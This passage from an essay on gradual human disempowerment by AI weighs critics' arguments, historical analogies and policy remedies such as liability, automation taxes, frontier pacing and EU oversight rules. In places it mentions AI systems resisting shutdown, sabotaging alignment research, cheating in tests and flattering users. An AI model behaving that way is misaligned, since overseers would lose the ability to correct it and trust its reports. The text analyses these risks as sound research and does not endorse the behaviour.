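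The first case looks more realistic for programming at present, since people steer most code changes at Google DeepMind and reviewers hold up work elsewhere. But r usually rises when companies have time to reorganise. A restaurant has to close if its cook walks out on Friday night, but with a year's warning it can switch to frozen meals. r could rise for planning too if companies redesigned their work to need less of it, as the ports did with packing.

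The more companies paid human planners, the more reason they would have to find ways to do without them. A company that paid 99% of its income to planners could save more by replacing them than by replacing anyone else. It might buy planning software, standardise its products so that they need less planning, or pay for research into AI that plans. Human planning would remain a bottleneck only if all of these failed.

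### Who the remaining planners would be

The model treats human planning as a single quantity and doesn't show how many people do it. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day. If a person has to spend ten minutes on each claim deciding what the AI should do next, the insurer needs about 238 people working seven hours a day. Alternatively, three people could design a fixed sequence of steps for the AI to follow on every claim. If 2% of claims don't fit and each of those takes a person half an hour, the insurer needs about 14 more people. Both arrangements depend on human planning, but the second employs about 17 people to do it instead of 238.

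Companies can reuse a plan at almost no cost, which favours the second arrangement. Pan and colleagues found that about a quarter of the deployed systems they surveyed served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day, and a small team can design the steps for all of those users. But most of the agents in the survey stopped for a person within ten steps, so many people were still involved in 2025. How much influence those people have depends on whether they can actually change what the agent does.

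High pay should attract more planners. In the model with r = −1 and A = 100, suppose training raises human planning from 1 to 20. Output rises from about 2 to 33, people still receive 83% of it, and pay for each unit of human planning falls only from 1.96 to 1.39. Such a society would have good reason to teach as many people as possible to plan, and those people would keep a great deal of influence.

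If language models plan badly, people will still be needed to plan, but it might be hard to train enough of them. A site manager usually learns to plan a building by first managing smaller jobs, and a lawyer learns to run a case by preparing documents for someone else's. If AI does the smaller jobs, fewer people will get that practice. Weak hiring of junior office workers in the United States would be an early sign of this, if AI turns out to be a main cause. Existing planners could also protect their pay by limiting entry, as professions have often done with licences and exams.

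If AI can't plan its own development, the most important planners might be the people who direct AI companies. A few thousand researchers and executives would decide what the next systems can do and whom they serve. They could disagree, resign or speak out, which AI systems might not do. But they would be accountable to voters only as far as governments required it.

British India shows how much a small group of planners can control when others carry out the work. In the early 20th century, roughly 1,000 senior officials of the Indian Civil Service governed around 300 million people, relying on huge numbers of Indian clerks, police and soldiers. Gandhi's non-cooperation campaign of 1920–22 exploited that reliance by asking Indians to leave government schools, courts and jobs. The campaign didn't end British rule, but it showed both sides how much the officials needed the people they governed.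 If AI had done the clerks' and soldiers' work, the same officials could have ignored a walkout.

### What weak planning would change

Bad planning by language models would do little to limit the harm from selection or from oversight that exists in name only. Workers whose jobs consist of short, checkable tasks might still lose their wages and their power to strike, even if their managers became more valuable.

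If language models plan badly, an economy that runs entirely without people would be much less likely. Automated companies that traded only with one another, as in Critch's production web, would need people to get them through droughts, broken supply chains and new laws, and those people could demand something in return. AI systems also couldn't organise lasting resistance to being switched off, which is one of the two things Clarke thought could make the loss of control permanent. The other, dependence, would remain. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to work without its AI can't switch it off safely, however badly the AI plans.

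The state might change the most. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Much of controlling a population consists of short tasks, such as recognising a face, reading a message or guarding a gate. AI could do these without planning anything, while a ruler and a few thousand loyal officials made the plans. Most citizens would then lose their influence to other people rather than to machines. Such rulers can quarrel, die or lose an uprising, so their power might be less permanent than control by AI. But it could still last a long time. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and for most of that period it had to rely entirely on human guards and informers.

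## Whether aligned AI or public resistance would stop it

A ruler with AI guards might keep power for decades, but the people he ruled would have AI too. If AI systems plan well and do what their users want, anyone could ask one where society is heading and how to change that. Several critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think this would prevent the worst outcomes. Others expect people to see the danger for themselves and resist.

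### Asking AI for advice

In online comments on the 2025 paper, critics argued that advice from AI could help people keep control. One of them assumed that developers had learned, at little extra cost, to align each AI system with the people it works for. A company's owners could then ask their AI what would happen if they let AI run the company. If it predicted that they would end up powerless, they would set things up differently. Their own wish to stay in control would be reason enough, even if they didn't care about humanity.

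Davidson similarly argues that few people would have to agree on a change of course, because only a few dozen control the governments and companies that lead in AI. Truthful AI advisers would tell these leaders what was coming. The leaders would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Repeating the two-firm game can give each firm a reason to keep oversight. A firm that drops oversight while its rival keeps it earns 14 instead of 10, a gain of 4 in that round. But if the rival responds by dropping oversight for good, both firms earn 8 in every later round, so the first firm loses 2 each time. It does better by keeping oversight if it values profit in the next round at more than two-thirds of the same profit now. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and if falling behind for one round doesn't put a firm out of business.

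Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave power concentrated among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. He argues that developers would have millions of AI systems working on alignment, and that these would either be aligned enough to improve one another or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would be the familiar threat of AI that seeks power.

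He even questions whether handing over decisions would be a loss, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than deciding for themselves would.

### Whose AI is it?

Kulveit replied to Davidson that whether aligned AI would solve the problem depends on what "aligned" means. He agrees that it would if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection, but he thinks people could still lose control to AI systems that are aligned only in the ordinary sense.

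Kulveit's main reason is that companies and governments will own the most capable systems. Suppose the US government uses AI throughout its departments. If the AI serves the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, leaving no person with much real power. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards a dictatorship, which he expects both citizens and the rest of the state to resist. He thinks many prime ministers and chief executives already serve their organisations more than they direct them.

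Today's chatbots fit this description to some extent. OpenAI's published rules for its models put the company's instructions first, then those of businesses that build products on the models, then the user's. Few people would object to this order when it stops a user from getting help with a bomb, but it could also limit advice about politics. Kulveit imagined an AI telling someone that only a massive reform of government would save his influence, then saying it couldn't help him achieve it.

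Davidson asked why the officials in charge would let this happen, since they could see it coming and change the AI's goals. He also pointed out that protecting citizens is one of a state's formal goals, so an AI loyal to the state ought to pursue it. His question is hard to answer if a handful of officials can change the AI's goals. His point about formal goals is weaker because institutions often neglect them, as the department behind Robodebt neglected its purpose of supporting people on low incomes.

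### When good advice isn't enough

Another of the paper's authors answered the critics with a story about two teams, A and B. Each tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, but team B adds that its people must stay in charge. Only the stronger team survives the week. Team A wins, but by then its people are no longer in charge.

The critic who had proposed asking AI for advice didn't accept that only one team would survive, since a company that has a bad week usually loses some sales and carries on. He also thought team B's AI could compete just as hard as team A's and still let people decide how to spend the profits. Keeping people alive would be cheap, because feeding everyone costs only about 1% of what the world produces.

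He then considered a harder case, in which two companies race to build powerful AI and the careful one is anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. Normally it would win half the time. If it stops for a month to work on safety, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, which is a third of the time. If the safety work has a 50% chance of succeeding, the company wins with a safe AI in one case out of six. The delay greatly reduces the company's chance of winning, but it happens only once.

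The outlook is worse if the loss of power recurs every year. A team that loses 1% of its power relative to its rival each year has 37% of its original relative power after a century and 13% after two. The paper's authors expect the loss to recur because people would need to check each new AI system before trusting it, and thorough checks take a lot of resources. The critic expects AI systems to take over the checking once they are aligned well enough. Neither side has data on how the resources needed for checking change as AI improves.

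Even perfect advice to each person may not solve a problem that people have to solve together. One of the authors imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty that no human could have designed. Or they might use their skill to make threats that nobody can withdraw, while the weaker states refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing their independence later. He said he didn't know whether such problems become easier or harder when everybody gets smarter at once.

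A treaty also has to divide its benefits, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that. If half the governments follow their advisers and the other half refuse, the race continues. Some leaders might understand the danger and accept it, because they would be rich and powerful for life and the loss would come after they died.

Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view, and added a problem about trust. One country's AI must inspect how another country's AI was built before it can confirm that the other AI will keep a promise. The second country refuses the inspection because the inspector might pass its secrets to a rival. In his story, people also prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, and companies stop selling anything else. Users rated Claude highly in conversations with potential for disempowerment, which makes this part of the story easier to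 believe.

He found the result more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't see a large threat. Developers need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check the answers, and he thinks this honesty might carry over to other subjects. AI companies could also keep truthful models for their own use.

### How kings lost their power

Kulveit's comparison with the British monarchy is relevant to whether leaders would notice they were losing power. His critic objected that the kings did notice, and gave in only after violence. Later monarchs gave up power more peacefully, but they knew that Louis XVI of France had been overthrown and executed.

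The Crown was vulnerable because it depended on other people. The textbook chapter *The English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution* describes early 17th-century English monarchs as having a small bureaucracy, no official standing army, and a Parliament that could refuse to approve their taxes. Loyal advice couldn't make up for that dependence. Charles I had a devoted and capable minister in the Earl of Strafford, but when Charles ran out of money for a war in Scotland, he had to summon Parliament, which demanded Strafford's death. Charles signed the order in 1641.

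Violence explains only part of the decline, however. The legal scholar David Schneiderman describes how the monarch continued to use wide powers, with the cabinet's help, after the revolution that removed James II in 1688. Most of these powers then faded through disuse, without another war between king and Parliament. Queen Anne was the last monarch to block a law passed by Parliament, in 1708, and William IV was the last to dismiss a government, in 1834. By 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot could describe the monarch's remaining rights as the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn.

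The history supports Kulveit's claim that an office can keep its palaces and ceremonies after losing its power, but it gives little support to the idea that the person in office won't notice. It also involves rivals who wanted the power for themselves. AI systems that behaved like those rivals would be strategic planners, unlike the systems in gradual disempowerment.

### If the critics are right

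If the critics are right, humanity as a whole could lose control only through misaligned AI or a grab for power by some people. Competition and dependence would still matter because they would make both more likely. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales reaches the related conclusion that AI could disempower people in various ways, but that the most radical kinds would require extremely powerful AI. He considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

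The critic who made the case for AI advice wrote that his argument shouldn't reassure a typical person, because such advice would protect only those who already have power. *Extreme power concentration*, a research overview published on LessWrong, warns that AI which reliably obeys its operators could still replace everyone else and make possible states more totalitarian and more stable than any before. Davidson adds that nobody would have to plan a coup, because the owners of AI could let markets take their course while everyone else lost their jobs and influence.

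The objection therefore barely weakens the case that most people would lose control to aligned AI, though it answers much of the case that everyone would. It also depends on alignment being thorough and taking few resources, and there isn't yet evidence of that in current systems. For example, even the most honest model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated.

### Shifted burdens

People who stood to lose their influence could still vote, protest and organise. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because AI would weaken people's influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. A remedy in one of these areas often makes people more dependent on another.

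Suppose AI has replaced nearly all paid work, and people live on $30,000 a year that the government funds by taxing AI companies. Voters could throw out a government that cut the payments, but they would first have to find out about the cuts and agree on what to do, and AI systems owned by the taxed companies write most of the news. The government could fund independent newspapers, but then the newspapers would depend on the government too.

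Problems in one area can also worsen problems in the others. If the companies threaten to move abroad, the government may lower their taxes. The companies can spend some of the savings persuading voters that the payments are wasteful. Cuts to the payments leave people with less money for campaigns and lawsuits, so the next tax cut meets less opposition.

Several safeguards are much less reassuring if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three safeguards has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail in one case out of a thousand. But if a single cause, such as people becoming unnecessary, makes all three fail together in 8% of cases, total failure is about 80 times as likely, even though each safeguard still has a 10% chance of failing.

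Davidson asked why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't instead keep one another on course, since they start out serving people fairly well. They might do so if, for example, citizens with a good income pay for honest journalism, which can expose officials who want to cut that income. The links between the three strengthen whichever influence is larger, toward serving people or away from it. Mutual reinforcement could therefore speed up a loss of control that had already begun, but it isn't evidence that one would begin.

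### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out the people who would resist the loss of control. He argues that all the feedback in the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues makes the loss worse. He finds little in either about how people interpret events, how they organise, or how organised groups come into conflict.

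How people interpret events matters because they act on what they believe. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it, even if high interest rates were the real cause. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. He imagines people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people AI has pushed aside forming two hostile camps.

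He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's response to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before any very powerful AI exists, so a widespread fear of losing control might prevent the loss. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly. If they do, a permanent, worldwide loss of control would be less likely.

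The criticism goes slightly too far. Kulveit and colleagues do say that a state can keep a market in check. They also consider the possibility of revolt, though mainly to argue that AI would help governments put it down. Jedlička uses history to suggest possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power and that people could still lose control permanently.

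A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Let L be the share of their influence that people have lost. Each year mutual reinforcement increases L by 20%, while resistance reduces it by up to 40%. But people who have less influence resist less effectively, so the reduction shrinks as L grows:

next year's L = L × [1 + 0.2 − 0.4 × (1 − L)]

If resistance weakens as people lose influence, there may be a point beyond which it comes too late. In an invented example, that point is a 50% loss of influence. If people have lost 40%, resistance reduces the loss to 38.4% the following year, and the loss keeps shrinking. If they have lost 60%, the loss grows to 62.4% and keeps growing.

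### Technologies that people restrained

English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. Farm labourers had more success in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. They destroyed threshing machines that had taken their winter work, and courts hanged 19 of them and sent nearly 500 to Australia. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale, and they judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century.

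Voters and governments have also restrained technologies peacefully. Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum, and the station has never produced nuclear power. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. The ban stood until June 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to lift it.

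Rejecting the technology meant giving up fairly little in both cases, because Austria could get electricity from other sources and airlines already had slower planes. Both technologies were also easy to detect, since nobody can hide a power station or a sonic boom. A country that kept AI out of most of its offices would give up much more if AI worked well, and it would struggle to detect companies that used AI anyway.

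The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is a closer comparison. The writers struck for 148 days, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios can't treat AI as a writer or make writers use it. The strike worked because the studios still needed scripts from people. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much, the studios could wait out the next strike. The writers limited AI while they still had bargaining power, and this kind of early resistance also works in the model above.

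### Public reactions to AI

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. Jedlička describes hunger strikes against AI companies, union campaigns, and attempts in 2026 to spoil the data that developers use for training. That year, people inside the AI industry also joined the calls to slow AI down. Jedlička thinks the protests so far are too small to stop AI from spreading, but could grow quickly if they merged with anger over jobs or surveillance.

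Opposition to the data centres that run AI has had more direct effects. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed by early 2025. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and noise, so people can slow the industry down without being worried about gradual disempowerment. However, a company that loses one site can often build in another county.

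Resistance could also put a country at a disadvantage. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed what might happen when millions of people have no work and can increase their income only through activism. Democracies that let them campaign might fall behind governments that restrict civil liberties. Countries would then face the same dilemma as the two firms, with freedom to protest at stake instead of oversight.

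The historical record suggests that people in at least some places would resist losing their influence. Resistance would probably slow the process in some countries and might stop it in a few. The record is less reassuring about a later stage, because the farm labourers, the voters and the writers all had something that those in charge needed or feared, and by then people might not.

### What would make the loss permanent

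A loss of influence could be large without being permanent. Clarke thought that only dependence on AI, or opposition from AI systems themselves, could make it permanent. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, argues that an off switch wouldn't be enough to prevent a permanent loss. One example is a hospital that can shut down its AI but whose staff have forgotten how to work without it.

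People have recovered from dependence of this kind when the old skills still existed somewhere. The US Navy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006, when satellites seemed to have made it pointless. It resumed the lessons within a decade, partly because an enemy might disable the satellites. Experienced navigators were still alive, and other schools had never dropped the subject. Companies have also reversed decisions to automate. In 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Bank cancelled 45 job cuts soon after introducing an AI system to answer calls, because calls had increased and the staff's union had challenged the cuts.

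A change can also last because nobody can reverse it alone. Jedlička uses the width of railway tracks as an example of this lock-in. Britain set a standard width by law in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same standard replace more than twenty others. A single railway that chose a different width would have cut itself off from its neighbours. But railways across the American South agreed to switch together, and in 1886 their workers moved one rail by three inches along some 11,500 miles of track in about two days. This was possible because the companies could agree on a date and had enough workers.

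The most relevant reversals are cases where people regained power over a state. In Poland, strikes in 1980 forced the communist government to accept Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members. The government banned Solidarity under martial law but agreed to negotiate after new strikes in 1988. Solidarity then won nearly every seat it was allowed to contest in the June 1989 election. The strikers had power because the shipyards and mines could not run without them. In Spain, democracy returned within three years of Franco's death in 1975.

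AI could weaken both routes. Strikes would do little in an economy that didn't need workers, and AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's orders after he died. Robodebt ended because courts could overrule the government and the government obeyed them. That protection would last only as long as people in power had a reason to respect the courts.

Davidson advises leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, arguing that a slow process gives people time to understand it and that they will have better AI to help them by then. That is reasonable for mistakes like the bank's, which showed up in weeks and which the bank could afford to correct. But people's influence can shrink while their incomes are still rising, as workers' share of income did in the earlier model of automation. By the time most people felt worse off, they might already have lost the power to strike, the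 skills and the independent courts that earlier generations used to recover.

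## What would reduce the risk

A remedy for gradual disempowerment has to be in place while people still have the power to insist on it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and they list partial measures instead. Politicians, economists and AI companies have proposed others, often to solve a different problem. To work, each would have to remove one of the causes of disempowerment, such as the incentive to delegate to AI or institutions' falling need for people.

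### Liability

In the two-firm game, firms keep people in charge if delegating without oversight costs enough. Liability can raise that cost by making a firm pay for the harm its AI does. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812.

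Making employers pay for accidents seems to have made work safer. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work in the United States would be over 20% more common without workers' compensation, the insurance that employers pay for. Liability for AI is getting broader. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by a faulty system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help someone whose loan application a bank's AI had wrongly refused.

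Liability stops protecting human oversight once AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose each wrong decision costs an insurer $10,000, and its staff get 1% of decisions wrong while its AI gets 0.2% wrong. Mistakes then cost an average of $100 per decision with staff and $20 with AI, so liability gives the insurer a reason to remove its staff. Its customers may well be better off, but nobody can sue over the resulting loss of human influence, because no single decision caused it.

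### Taxes on automation

A tax can also change the incentive, but only if it falls on the decision to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on each automated task would stop firms from automating too much, and that a universal basic income or taxes on profits wouldn't.

In the earlier example, replacing a worker saved a firm $70 and cost the ten firms $35 in lost sales, of which the firm bore $3.50. A tax of $31.50 per worker replaced would make it bear the rest. Its gain would fall from $66.50 to $35, the same as the gain to all ten firms, so it would automate only as much as suited the group. In general, the tax should be ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ is the lost sales per worker replaced and N is the number of firms. A 20% tax on profits would leave the firm with $53.20 of its $66.50, and it would automate exactly as much as before.

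American taxes favour automation over employing people. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. A government could start by narrowing that gap, which would be simpler than inventing a new tax. South Korea took a small step of this kind in 2017, when it announced a cut to its tax break for automation equipment.

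A tax on automation would be hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as an automated task. A bank that dismisses 100 loan officers has clearly automated something, but a new bank that never hired any would owe nothing unless the tax office could estimate how many people it would otherwise have employed. Companies could also move to countries without the tax.

Governments can pay firms to keep workers. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* also supports wage insurance, which pays people who move to a lower-paid job some or all of the difference in wages. The United States has offered this to some older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more in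 the long run, and that the scheme paid for itself. But wage insurance only works while there are other jobs to move to.

### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that the letter asks for preparation and doesn't call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the letter played down those dangers.

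The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the game the two firms face over oversight. A promise wouldn't be enough, so the tools would have to let each side check what the other was doing.

Amodei signed the letter, and went further that autumn. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 30 November he outlined a possible law for companies that build the most capable models. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, it would include:

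- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new model or begins using it internally
- mandatory outside testing, with government power to block a release or a training run
- independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a "speed limit" to stop AI from improving itself without people
- limits on how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

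In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

The speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using an existing model of AI progress, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

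*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This is evidence that a leading company can slow down a little by itself, though not that it could do so for long.

A federal law is some way off. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but one expert told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic to Amodei's proposals as chilly. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked AI companies to act together without waiting for Congress. In their letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), they argued that coordinating the pace of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a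 catastrophe.

Slower training might do little to slow delegation to AI, because most organisations don't yet use everything their current models can do. Suppose today's models could do 50% of an insurer's tasks, the insurer has handed over 20%, and it hands over another six percentage points a year. The insurer would take five years to reach 50%, and a one-year delay to the next generation of models wouldn't affect it before then. Slower training would matter sooner in programming, where companies adopt new models almost as soon as they appear.

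Competition may also move to whatever an agreement leaves out. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships and largely kept to the limits for over a decade. But they also raced to build large cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't restrict. AI companies that agreed to train models more slowly might compete harder to put existing ones into banks, ministries and armies.

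Limiting how AI is used would address delegation more directly than slowing its training. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei opposes handing government over to AI but favours letting it do many specific tasks, such as driving or designing drugs. Amodei also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs. His five principles don't include a limit on use, but slower training could still help indirectly by giving courts and legislatures time to write one.

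### Rules that don't require proof of intent

Selection can produce false advertisements without anyone knowing which ones are false, so there might be nobody to punish under a law against deliberate lying. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against an advertisement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers, whatever the advertiser intended. If the expected fines outweigh the extra sales, a shop that selects for profit will begin to discard its misleading advertisements, even if it never learns why they cost it money.

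Competition law is harder to apply to pricing software because it mostly requires an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against customers who had sued Las Vegas hotels for using the same pricing software. The customers had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another to use it, and the court held that each hotel's separate contract with the software company didn't restrain competition.

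In a settlement with the US Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, agreed to stop using landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. It may still train its models on confidential data that is at least a year old. The settlement also provides for a court-appointed monitor.

Two states have made the agreement easier to prove or less important. Since January 2026, California has let people sue over shared pricing software without first offering facts to rule out that the companies acted independently. The same law bans companies from coercing others into adopting the software's recommended prices. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly following software that coordinates rents, even if the landlords have never spoken to one another.

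Other laws cover "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses a customer's personal data to decide what to charge them. In June 2026 New York's legislature voted to ban prices based on data such as browsing history, income or location, and sent the bill to the governor. *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Maryland and Connecticut had already passed bans, and that a consumer advocate thought New York's was stronger but still flawed. New Jersey passed a ban in July and also froze new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). New York City's council approved its own ban in November, making it the second city to do so, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

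These laws show that legislatures can act quickly against a use of algorithms that voters dislike, but it is too early to tell whether the laws lower prices. None would cover the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. The laws restrict the data that go into a price or the way companies share software, and those programs used only past prices and shared no software.

A rule could be based on prices instead. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed a test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024). A regulator would use a seller's records to check whether it could have earned much more by charging different prices, assuming its rivals' prices stayed the same. A seller that repeatedly passes up easy profits may be helping to keep prices high. In the earlier example of two sellers, B earned an average of $25 per round while A charged $99. B could have earned $98 per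 round by undercutting A every time, so it would fail the test even though it had made no threats or agreements.

An innocent seller could fail too, such as a shop that keeps its prices steady because its customers hate sudden changes. Regulators would need a lot of data and expertise, and would have to let sellers explain themselves. Judging results also requires somebody to decide what a good result is, which is easier for the price of a lamp than for a news feed.

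### Making oversight real

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt in law to keep people in control of AI decisions. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its decisions and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

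Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, so these rules would apply to the bank with the overworked loan officer. They address three of the four conditions for real control: knowledge, the power to change a decision and, to some extent, the consequences of doing so. They cover the fourth, time, much less. The Act doesn't limit how many applications one officer may review in a day.

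The rules also aren't in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Even good rules on oversight may fail. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded from research on automation bias and similar problems that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

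A person can sign off on a decision with almost no review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A law that only required a doctor to make the final decision might not have changed this.

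Green proposes that organisations justify an algorithm before they use it. A government agency would have to explain why the algorithm suits the task and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Robodebt might not have passed the first step, since the department's own analysis had cast doubt on income averaging.

An organisation could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports already do this with software that adds images of guns and knives to the X-rays of real luggage, and they record how many the screeners notice. If a bank hid 20 bad decisions among a loan officer's cases each month and she caught five, it would know that she was catching about a quarter of errors. A regulator could require her to catch most of them, and the bank would then have to give her enough time to do so.

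A right to contest decisions also lets the people affected check them. EU data protection law generally gives people the right to have a person review an important decision that a machine made alone. A lender might try to avoid such a review by having an employee approve whatever a credit-scoring company's program suggests. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

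Most people never use such rights. The health research organisation KFF found that insurers on the US government's HealthCare.gov marketplace rejected about 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these rejections, although insurers reversed 44% of those appealed. Contesting decisions works better when one case can correct many others, as Ms Masterton's challenge to Robodebt did.

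AI could make it much easier to appeal government decisions. Amodei proposes that anyone facing action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A welfare recipient could then ask their AI to check the department's arithmetic and find the relevant law. An equally capable AI might still help the recipient less if the department spent $1,000 on computing power for the case and the recipient had only $10.

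### Income and rights that don't depend on work

Governments could try to give people income and political power that they would keep even if nobody needed their work. Better oversight wouldn't restore the influence people lose when institutions stop needing them.

Alaska has done this on a small scale. In 1976 its voters changed the state constitution to put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly dividend. But the constitution protects the fund, not the dividend. In 2016, when oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the next year because the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget like any other spending. Alaskans were angry, and the next governor won office promising a full dividend, but politicians still set the amount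 each year.

Giving people their own shares would make them less dependent on a yearly budget. In 2025 the United States created investment accounts for children and promised $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grew by 7% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,400 when the child turned 18. The account would have to be about 300 times as large to reach the $1 million that replaced a wage in the earlier example. Amodei supports universal capital accounts as a response to lasting job losses. They would cost least to set up before AI companies' shares rise further, but voters also see the least need for them then.

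Owning shares doesn't by itself give people a say in how companies use AI, but a large public fund can have more influence. Norway's oil fund, for example, owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and votes at thousands of company meetings a year. It could vote against directors who removed human oversight. But the fund's managers answer to Norway's parliament, so this would strengthen the state more than individual Norwegians.

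Political rights have often depended on economic status. Until 1918, British men who received poor relief usually lost the right to vote in parliamentary elections. If AI did most of the work and most people lived on benefits, a rule like that would take away their vote.

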